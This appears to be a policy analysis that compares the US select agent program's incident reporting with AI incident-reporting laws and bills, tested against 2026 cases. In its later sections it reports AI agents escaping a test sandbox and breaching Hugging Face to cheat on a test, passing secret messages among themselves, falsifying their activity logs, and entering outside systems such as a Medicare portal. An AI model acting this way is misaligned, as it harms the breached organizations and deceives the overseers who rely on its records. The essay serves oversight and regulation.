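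The available comparison groups are poor. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the Army developed biological weapons, laboratory infections killed three people from 1943 through 1969, an average of one every nine years. At that rate, the chance of 22 years without a death would be about 9 percent. Laboratories have probably become safer since then, but better safety cabinets and drugs would have saved lives even without a register.

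Removing *Brucella* from the list in January 2025 created a more useful comparison group but ended the exposure reports that would have been the best data. Doctors must still report brucellosis to state health departments, and researchers could use those reports to check whether infections among laboratory workers rise.

Few people are paid to do biosafety research. CSIS's *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed* blamed underinvestment for how little specialists know about how accidents happen and which precautions are worth their cost. It proposed a budget of $10 million a year.

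### Which aims the program has met

The program has done best at finding out who holds select agents. In late 2002, shortly before the possession rules took effect, some laboratory safety experts expected them to cover 200 to 250 laboratories. The committee that drafted the rules counted 1,653 with listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. The government needed a count because even specialists' estimates could be wrong by a factor of about seven.

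The register also helps in emergencies. In 2024 officials contacted 26 registered entities that storms might have affected, to check that their agents were secure, and none needed help. The register still does not include forgotten vials or people who ignore the law.

The program also denies access to people the law bars, if they apply. Scientists seem to value this. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) cites a survey in which 93.4 percent of investigators said that select agents should be regulated. Respondents considered the FBI's check the most effective part of the rules. Morse, a CDC scientist who had helped design the original 1996 framework, was not a neutral observer, but he acknowledged how little evidence there was on the program's effects. The survey measures only opinion, and Bruce Ivins would probably have passed the FBI's check.

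The evidence on accidents is weaker. Infections seem to have become rarer relative to reported releases, but no one kept comparable figures before 2003, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the program.

Congress created the program mainly to prevent deliberate misuse, but there is less evidence about whether it does that than about its other effects. No known attack since 2003 has used an agent from a registered laboratory. But if such attacks would happen once every 25 years on average without the program, there would still have been a 41 percent chance of seeing none by the end of 2024.

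Attackers also have other sources. In April 2013 James Everett Dutschke, a Mississippi martial arts instructor, mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a US senator. Ricin is a select toxin, but it comes from castor beans, which anyone can buy. Casadevall and Relman (2010), in *Microbial threat lists*, questioned whether to regulate by list at all. In Morse's summary, they argued that the rules help most with agents that no longer circulate, such as smallpox, or that are hard to find in nature. Many others live in American soil or animals, where someone with some training in microbiology could collect them.

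Synthetic DNA may give attackers another way to get dangerous agents. The program's rules cover only whole genomes, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, so they leave out shorter sequences that could also be dangerous. The program therefore protects best against theft from laboratories, and that protection matters most for the few agents that an attacker could hardly get anywhere else.

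### Fewer papers for the money

Casadevall and Relman also argued that the list could leave the country more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics, because strict rules would slow the research that leads to vaccines and treatments.

The best attempt to measure such an effect is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010), from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers analysed papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after the two laws. They left out papers that the rules wouldn't affect, such as reviews of earlier work, and compared the rest with research funding recorded in two databases. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

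The table uses the figures Morse gives for the study. Its last column divides each increase in cost by the increase for *Klebsiella*, to adjust for anything that made research in general more expensive.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
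| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | — |

Sources disagree about the control, *Klebsiella*. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported no change for it. If so, the larger increases would need no adjustment.

The study can't establish that the laws caused the fall in papers per million dollars, although The Scientist headlined its article *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Congress greatly increased spending on anthrax and Ebola research at about the time it passed the laws. *Klebsiella* research, the control, had neither the new rules nor the new money, so it can't separate their effects. New money often goes first to buildings, equipment and staff, and developing a vaccine produces fewer papers per dollar than basic research, so papers per million dollars might have fallen steeply even without the new rules. Morse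 added that the study didn't consider what kind of research scientists were doing or the rising cost of animal experiments.

The total number of papers on the two pathogens rose markedly after the laws, so the rules did not stop the research. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Work on both spread to more institutions, and military laboratories collaborated more. More new scientists entered the field than the extra funding would explain, although many soon left. Morse suggested that some of those who left were graduate students who had finished their degrees.

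Dias and colleagues also interviewed researchers by phone. Most said that collaboration had increased since 2002, but that sharing organisms and visiting other laboratories had become slower and more tedious. Nearly all complained about the paperwork. Together, the results suggest that the rules made research slower and more expensive, though nobody has measured well by how much.

### Compliance bills and lost collections

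*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with people at universities, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories. Interviewees said that background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 work can cost more than $2,000 a person. At $2,000 each, an entity with 39 approved people, the program's average, would spend about $78,000. Security equipment costs about as much to maintain as to buy and install, and universities have no federal grants for its upkeep.

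The effect on research depends on who pays for compliance. Firms that run select agent experiments under contract add the cost to their fees, so the government, which funds most of this work, gets less research for its money. Public health and veterinary laboratories often have to pay from their own tight budgets. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades.

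Delays can burden laboratories as much as the expense of equipment. The FBI's check takes one to a few months for an American citizen and can take much longer for a foreigner, according to Berger and colleagues. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay people who were not yet allowed to do the work. Several institutions cut or ended programs for visiting scientists. One university veterinary laboratory stayed out of the program partly because it often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

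The interviews covered a limited number of people, and Berger and colleagues did not try to calculate a national total. It can also be hard to tell which rules caused a cost. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that government agencies have added their own stricter requirements for select agents. A military laboratory's costs may therefore come more from the Pentagon's requirements than from the program's.

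Some scientists destroyed microbes from their collections in response to the select agent list. *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List* (Casadevall and Imperiale, 2010) confirmed at least 13 cases through a questionnaire sent to microbiologists. The losses included viruses, bacteria and fungi. Michael Imperiale cautioned that the survey couldn't show how common the practice was and might underestimate it, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Old collections can unexpectedly become valuable, as stored influenza viruses did when scientists were trying to understand the 2009 pandemic strain.

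Morse noted that the program had tried to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that others had probably been lost earlier for lack of money. Destroying an unused collection also prevents its theft, which was one aim of the rules. The serious loss is of strains that exist nowhere else, and the number of those can't be determined from the 13 confirmed cases.

Fear of prosecution probably contributed to the destruction of specimens. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was asked to clear out a freezer and kept some frozen tissue containing anthrax bacteria. In July 2002, federal prosecutors charged him under the PATRIOT Act with unjustified possession of a select agent. His supervisors had told investigators that saving specimens was ordinary practice, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. A scientist who read about the case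 might have decided that destroying specimens was safer than keeping them.

### Why laboratories leave

From 2015 through 2024, 105 entities withdrew from the program. Berger and colleagues found that the cost of security was a major factor in many decisions to leave and discouraged other laboratories from joining. The three entities that left in 2024 told the program only that they no longer needed select agents.

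Both explanations can be true of the same laboratory. A company that finds security too expensive may close its laboratory, hire a contractor, and then no longer need the agents. Other laboratories leave when a scientist retires or a grant ends. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all 105 departures to regulation, but the stated reasons do not rule out cost as a factor.

The program has shrunk. At the end of 2012 it had more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people, according to Morse. At the end of 2024 it had 230 facilities and 8,902 approved people. Approved transfers fell by half, from 463 in 2015 to 231 in 2024. Some of the early decline may have come about because the 2012 rules removed agents from the list. The fall in approved people is also consistent with accounts Berger and colleagues heard that institutions were restricting access to save money.

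Having fewer people with access and fewer packages in transit improves security but may set back research. The program publishes nothing that would show whether a laboratory had lost interest in plague or was close to a better treatment.

### Who can see the reports

The 2002 act keeps most laboratory filings from the public. It bars federal agencies from releasing registration and transfer records under the Freedom of Information Act if they show who holds an agent or where. It also protects notices that an agent has been stolen, lost or released, and details of a laboratory's security. Agencies can withhold the identifying parts of inspection reports if they decide that publishing them would endanger the public.

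The act requires a yearly report to Congress on the number and nature of thefts, losses and releases. The public had no annual report until June 2016, when the program published its figures for 2015. Publication followed an internal review at the CDC and recommendations from a federal committee on the regulations, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016).

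Secrecy improves security, because a public list of buildings that hold plague bacteria, with the names of staff who have access, would help a thief choose a target or find someone to bribe. Secrecy may also encourage reporting, since a manager who expects press coverage has a reason to dismiss a spill as trivial.

Scientists publish papers on select agents under the names of their universities, and the locations of most maximum-containment laboratories are well known. Someone looking for anthrax could learn a lot about who studies it from a medical library. Secrecy therefore does more to protect freezer locations and alarm systems than to hide which institutions do the research.

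It also hinders laboratories from learning from one another. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) found that institutions did not regularly share successful practices, which made them less efficient and their compliance less consistent. The program has since expanded its training. In 2024 it ran three webinars for Responsible Officials, each with about 250 people or more, and sent 36 bulletins. The webinars and bulletins mainly reach people already in the program, but most reported exposures happen outside it.

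The annual report could be more useful without naming anyone. It lists typical causes of releases but not how many releases each one caused, although laboratories already provide this information on Form 3. Those counts would help a biosafety officer choose between better gloves and safer needles, and they would not help someone trying to steal an agent.

Publishing a lesson doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In July 2014 the CDC published an account of how its scientists had mistaken live anthrax for dead, but Dugway kept shipping live spores until May 2015.

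### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

American aviation has a system designed to overcome the fear of reporting. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crew.

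The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic can now send NASA an account of an error or near miss. NASA's analysts may ask for more details before removing the names. They add many of the anonymous accounts to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

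The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish the people who send them. It will usually waive the penalty for someone who breaks a rule unintentionally, reports it to NASA within 10 days, and has a clean recent record. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and aircraft operators must still report accidents to federal investigators.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in aviation and eight other industries. They found that few systems combine learning from mistakes with punishing them, because people won't volunteer information that could get them fined. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. One study they cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. No one has a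 comparable estimate for accidents with select agents.

In the select agent program, the same officials who receive a report of a needlestick can also inspect the laboratory and refer it for fines. The inspectors general run confidential reporting systems, but these mainly handle complaints about possible violations.

A scheme like NASA's could operate alongside Form 3, run by a body with no power over laboratories. It would be especially useful for near misses that the rules don't require anyone to report, such as a spill that stays inside a safety cabinet. A technician could describe how she spilled a flask without worrying that her employer would lose its registration. Mandatory reports would still be needed, because voluntary ones can't show how often accidents happen and a laboratory that wants to hide an infection won't volunteer it.

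Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so one pilot's mistake is hard to pick out. Only eight registered entities have maximum-containment laboratories, so an account of a monkey biting a scientist during an Ebola experiment might identify the laboratory to everyone in the field. Analysts could leave out the name of the virus or wait until they had several similar accounts, but other laboratories would get the lesson with less detail or later.

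## What AI developers must report and how the incidents of 2026 test the rules

Any reporting system depends on its definition of an incident. A laboratory must report that a researcher may have had contact with a select agent, even if she doesn't fall ill. California's AI law mostly requires a report only after someone has been hurt, and the bills in Congress fall between the two. The 2026 cases in which AI models from several companies got into computer systems without permission show how much the definition matters.

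### Definitions and deadlines

| Law or bill | What counts as an incident | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
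| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
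| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed the code | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Unauthorized access to weights, or their alteration or theft; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception, as in California | Frontier developers | Commerce Department | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent |
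| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Attempts by a model to evade control or gain unauthorized access; theft of weights and credible attempts at it; certain dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Commerce Department | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Outside testing: interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days |
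| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Any event that materially increases certain safety or security risks | Anyone, voluntarily | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None |

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to any incident in 2026.

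The deadlines in the table are hard to compare directly because they start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the text of the July FRONTIER Act on Rep. Trahan's website, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an engineer sees strong signs on Monday that model weights were stolen, and her company confirms the theft on Friday, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would probably fall on Thursday, before the company was certain. California's would fall 15 days after the confirmation. The FRONTIER Act's June draft, *Great American AI Act*, had also allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

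The rules also differ in what a report must contain. California requires only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" amend its report, according to the statute's text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. Moran's bill would also require developers to report what they know about the suspected attacker, the weakness or failed safeguard, and the implications for national security, and to send supplements as they learn more. Companies that signed the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

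Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), is strict about releases but lenient about incidents. A company would have to register each frontier model and give the National Security Agency access to it at least 21 days before release. The government could have this access without ever being told that the model had broken into someone's computers during testing.

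### Waiting for harm

Three of California's four categories of reportable incidents require actual harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes one as loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The theft of model weights must also cause death or bodily injury to qualify. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not require the developer to tell the state. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory would have to report a stolen vial of plague bacteria immediately, even if the police had already recovered it.

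The category for catastrophic risk has an even higher threshold, covering harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A state government would presumably learn of such an event without a report from the developer. Arnold and Llerena argue that a basic, inexpensive report shouldn't depend on harm this severe, since its purpose is to give officials new information.

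The July FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control. This is a large improvement, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a model was never out of control if it ignored an instruction and then stopped when told to.

Moran's bill comes closest to the program's rule on exposure. It covers a model's attempt to evade oversight, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Its near-miss clause applies when serious harm was likely and only luck or someone other than the developer prevented it. If the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, that clause requires no report. Laboratories, by contrast, must report an escape from a safety cabinet even when their other protection worked. If officials hear only about failed safeguards, they can't learn which ones work or how often developers have to rely on the last one.

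All of the American proposals except Warner's sensibly make some exception for testing. Developers provoke their models into deceiving people or attacking dummy computer systems so that they can find these abilities before users do. If every successful test counted as an incident, careful developers would have to file far more reports than careless ones.

California, the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill exclude certain behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a broader exception, which covers everything that happens in red-teaming "or other structured testing". The rule for laboratories is simpler. A scientist who infects a mouse inside a safety cabinet has nothing to report, but she must file a report if the bacteria get out of the cabinet, whatever the purpose of the experiment. An AI law could similarly exempt whatever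 a model does inside its test environment and require a report as soon as the model affects anything outside it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safety filters for the test and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Fortune, 2026).

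The attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected it and announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had been responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It told the public the next day. On July 28 it disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts at other services. One belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database.

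The table applies each rule to the breach as if it had been in force and counts the deadline from July 20.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Doubtful; a state official said no | August 4 |
| New York RAISE Act | Doubtful, for the same reasons | July 23 |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach, if the code reaches internal tests | July 25 |
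| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably, as loss of control | July 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as unauthorized access | July 27 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful, because it began in a structured test | August 4 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Yes, but only voluntarily | None |

California's law was the only American one in force. Nobody was reported injured, so the breach could qualify only under the fourth category, deception. Arnold and Llerena divided that category into three conditions: the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and its conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company.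 They were unsure whether the first was met and considered the third the hardest to satisfy.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation, which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used, and about 700 joined the attack.

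Falsified logs are much better evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had in July, and they strengthen the case under the first condition. The third condition is still open to dispute. The sequence of events also shows a flaw in the definition. Outside investigators took several weeks to establish a fact that helps decide whether the developer had to report, so the duty to report can depend on the results of an investigation that might not start without a report.

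The *AI Kill Switch Act* might not have covered the breach either, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. Broadband Breakfast raised this doubt in November. The bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, so its sponsors could not have written the testing exception with this case in mind. A prosecutor could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could fairly claim that its evaluation qualified. Lieu and Moran could settle the question by adding one sentence that limits the exception to effects inside the test environment.

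OpenAI announced its role within a day of finding it, sooner than any of the bills would have required, so the case is weak evidence for shorter deadlines. It is better evidence for requiring developers to report smaller problems, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Nobody outside the company can tell how alarming that activity looked at the time, but under a rule like the one for laboratories, officials might have heard about it some two months before the attack and asked whether the test environment was secure.

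A mandatory report could also have covered questions that the voluntary investigation left out. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to events between June 26 and July 13, and they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how difficult the environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach and how quickly it warned the victims. California's four items would have covered almost none of this.

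### Medicare, Anthropic and Gemini

The other three cases took much longer to become known. On June 18 an OpenAI system reportedly gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government reportedly learned of this 84 days later, on September 10.

Whether OpenAI would have broken a deadline depends on when it learned of the access. If it knew on the first day, a report would have been due by June 21 under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, June 25 under Moran's and July 3 under California's. If it discovered the access only in September, while reviewing old records, it could have met all three. Lieu's bill would be more likely to apply if the system was doing ordinary work than if it was being tested. If access to a health portal injured nobody, it would again be reportable under California's definition only as deception.

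None of the American rules expressly requires the developer to warn the victim, which in this case was a foreign government. Australia's own data-breach law requires the body that holds the records to give notice, but that body can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Similarly, a hospital can't report a select agent it doesn't know it is handling.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, that its models had breached three organizations. The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach therefore went undisclosed for at least three months, though Anthropic may not have known about it for all of that time.

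These breaches are a harder test for Moran's bill than the attack on Hugging Face. A model might be told to break into a practice target but, because of a configuration error, reach a real company instead. It would then have done what the evaluation was designed to elicit. If the model was not in public use and the developer could show that it would behave differently if it were, the bill's exception might apply even though a real company had been attacked. "Loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act is no easier to apply, because the model arguably followed its instructions and the people who set up the test made the mistake. By contrast, a laboratory has to report a spill whether the scientist or the equipment was at fault.

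Google reportedly confirmed in September that tests of its Gemini models had led to breaches in May, three to five months earlier. As with the other cases, whether any deadline would have passed depends on when the company discovered the breaches. A developer that rarely checks its test records discovers less, so a deadline that starts at discovery gives it no reason to look. Moran's "reasonably believes" wording is slightly better, but a company can't form a reasonable belief about logs nobody has read. The law would need to separately require developers to review the records of risky tests within a fixed time, such as 48 hours after each test ends.

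No report filed under California's law about any of these cases has become public. Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the breaches at Anthropic, similar ones at Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A company could still have filed a report as a precaution without the public knowing, because such reports are confidential.

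After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own. Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 was broader than the law, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether a breach with limited damage had "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm.

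### Who sees the reports

California accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through a website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In principle, Hugging Face could have used the website before OpenAI came forward. State officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. All of these filings are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

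From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary counts no incidents, that would suggest that none of the 2026 breaches were reported. A count of one or two would be harder to interpret, because readers couldn't tell which company had filed or whether it had reported an incident not publicly known. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal summary from 2028.

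Removing the names offers less protection than it would in a larger industry, because few companies train frontier models. Anyone who followed the news that summer would recognize OpenAI in an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models. Warner's bill would go further than a yearly summary by creating a public database of individual incidents, which would hide the parties' identities unless they consented to be named. Officials would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Outside researchers would learn more from such a database than from annual totals, but companies might volunteer less information to it.

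Moran's bill offers developers the strongest protection. According to the text from Rep. Moran's office, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the information to prevent harm and could punish a company for violating the reporting law. Prosecutors could pursue the underlying conduct with evidence obtained independently.

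This resembles the arrangement pilots have with NASA, but it would also protect reports of serious events, such as a theft of weights that the company's carelessness made possible. A regulator might learn from a company's report that the company's test environment was insecure and then be unable to use the report to require better security. Protecting reports of near misses but not of serious incidents would follow the aviation model more closely.

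The bill would also require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of every report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing. Congress has good reason to want this information, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leaked description of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker.

### What developers object to

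The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement's first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check.

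The forum wants near misses to stay in voluntary channels like this one. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with unimportant cases and discourage companies from speaking freely to one another. If every warning to a competitor could trigger a report to the government, a company's lawyers would advise it to give fewer warnings. A law could avoid this by basing the duty on the event, regardless of whether the company had discussed it with anyone.

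The concern about volume is weaker. If the law had required a report whenever a model entered an outside system without permission, the publicly known breaches of 2026 would have produced about nine reports, counting Hugging Face, Medicare, the German website, Anthropic's three, at least one at Meta and at least two involving Gemini. Even if ten times as many had gone undisclosed, the total of about 100 would be roughly a third of the number of reports the select agent program handled in 2024. Sharing information among developers also does not help the victims. The forum has so far tried its system only among its members and is still exploring how to share information with governments.

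Some of the bills would create the flood of reports that the forum fears. Moran's bill would make certain *capabilities* reportable, including any that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks. Most new frontier models might meet that description, and a developer could reasonably wonder whether to report once per model, once per test or every week. Officials need this information, but it would fit better in a notice filed before the model's release than in an incident report.

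The forum also complains, rightly, that vague terms lead companies to interpret the same rule differently. Reasonable people can disagree over whether a model "deceived" its developer or whether an event "materially increases" a risk. Warner's bill requires officials to publish examples of events that materially increase a risk, which would help, but the guidance would not be binding. A rule based on observable events would work better. A company can usually determine from its records whether a model sent commands to a computer it had no permission to use, much as a laboratory can tell whether a needle went through a glove.

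The forum's third objection is that short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. That would be a serious problem if the first report had to explain the cause, but the select agent program asks for basic facts immediately and for causes a week later. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar approach when reporting would interfere with the response. In less urgent cases, they would accept slower, periodic reports so that engineers can deal with the problem first.

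The forum also points out that a duty to report does not give the government the ability to respond, which lawmakers tend to overlook. A notice about stolen weights that arrives on a Saturday is of little use if nobody reads it until Monday. The Commerce Department would need staff on call who could reach the FBI, the cloud providers and the likely victims.

### Proposals for combining systems

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where companies could tell the government about failures, security breaches and other hazards. Companies would find the hub easy to accept, but it would depend on their willingness to report embarrassing events. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, 2024) suggested combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. California already has a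 partial version of this system. It requires reports of critical incidents on frontier models, encourages them for other general-purpose models and lets anyone file a report.

Alejandro Ortega's *Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems* (2025) would have developers prepare a case that a frontier system is safe for national security before deploying it, notify a government agency of incidents afterwards, and work with the agency to correct their procedures. It draws on existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-sciences research. It covers incidents after deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

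A federal system could spare developers duplicate filings. California's law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chose this route would follow the federal standard, and breaking it would also violate state law. The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports. Anthropic's draft bill would instead override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. The bill would also give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

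Governments could also share information across borders. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows confidential sharing with countries that have signed an agreement to protect the information. Without such sharing, an American official might learn from a newspaper about an incident that an American company had already reported to the EU.

### A two-stage form for an AI incident

The form below adapts Form 3, with a first notice due within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within seven days. The entries show how OpenAI could have completed it for the Hugging Face breach, based on what is now public. OpenAI did not file such a form, and only the company knows some of the answers.

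| Field | Closest field for a laboratory | Entry for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| **First notice, due July 21** | | |
| Developer and models | Institution, agent and strain | OpenAI; GPT-5.6 Sol and one unreleased model |
| Type of incident | Theft, loss or release | Release: agents left the test environment and entered another company's systems |
| Date of incident and of discovery | The same | July 11–13; discovered July 20 |
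| Where the agents went | Where the pathogen went | The internet and Hugging Face; possibly elsewhere |
| Affected organizations, and when the developer told them | People exposed | Hugging Face, which found the breach itself; OpenAI to give the date of contact |
| Response so far | The same | Containment has begun |
| Remaining hazard | The same | Not currently known |
| **Full report, due July 27** | | |
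| Severity | The same | High |
| What the models were doing | Circumstances of the release | Internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Safeguards in place | Protective equipment | Isolated environment without internet access; some safety filters off |
| Did the models hide their actions? | None | Unsure, so counted as yes |
| Earlier warning signs | None | Irregular activity in May |
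| Law enforcement contacts | The same | OpenAI to complete |
| Causes and remedies | The same | Investigation continuing |
| **Supplements** | | |
| Further victims | None | July 28: a customer of Modal Labs and other outside accounts |
| Scale and concealment | None | August: about 700 agents joined the attack; some logs were false |

OpenAI could have filled in most of the first notice with what it announced on July 21, so a 24-hour deadline would have been realistic. It would not have had to say why the agents escaped or whether they posed a catastrophic risk. Officials could decide how serious the breach was after reading the notice.

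The supplements matter more here than they do for most laboratory accidents. OpenAI named further victims on July 28, a day after the full report would have been due, and the evidence of false logs emerged a month later. A developer should therefore be required, not just permitted as in California, to correct its report whenever it finds a new victim or learns that an earlier answer was wrong.

The form adds a question about earlier warning signs because a breach may be the latest in a series. It would also require the developer to explain any delay in telling victims. If OpenAI noticed the access to Medicare's portal on the day it happened, a first notice would have been due on June 19, 83 days before the Australian government reportedly learned of the access.
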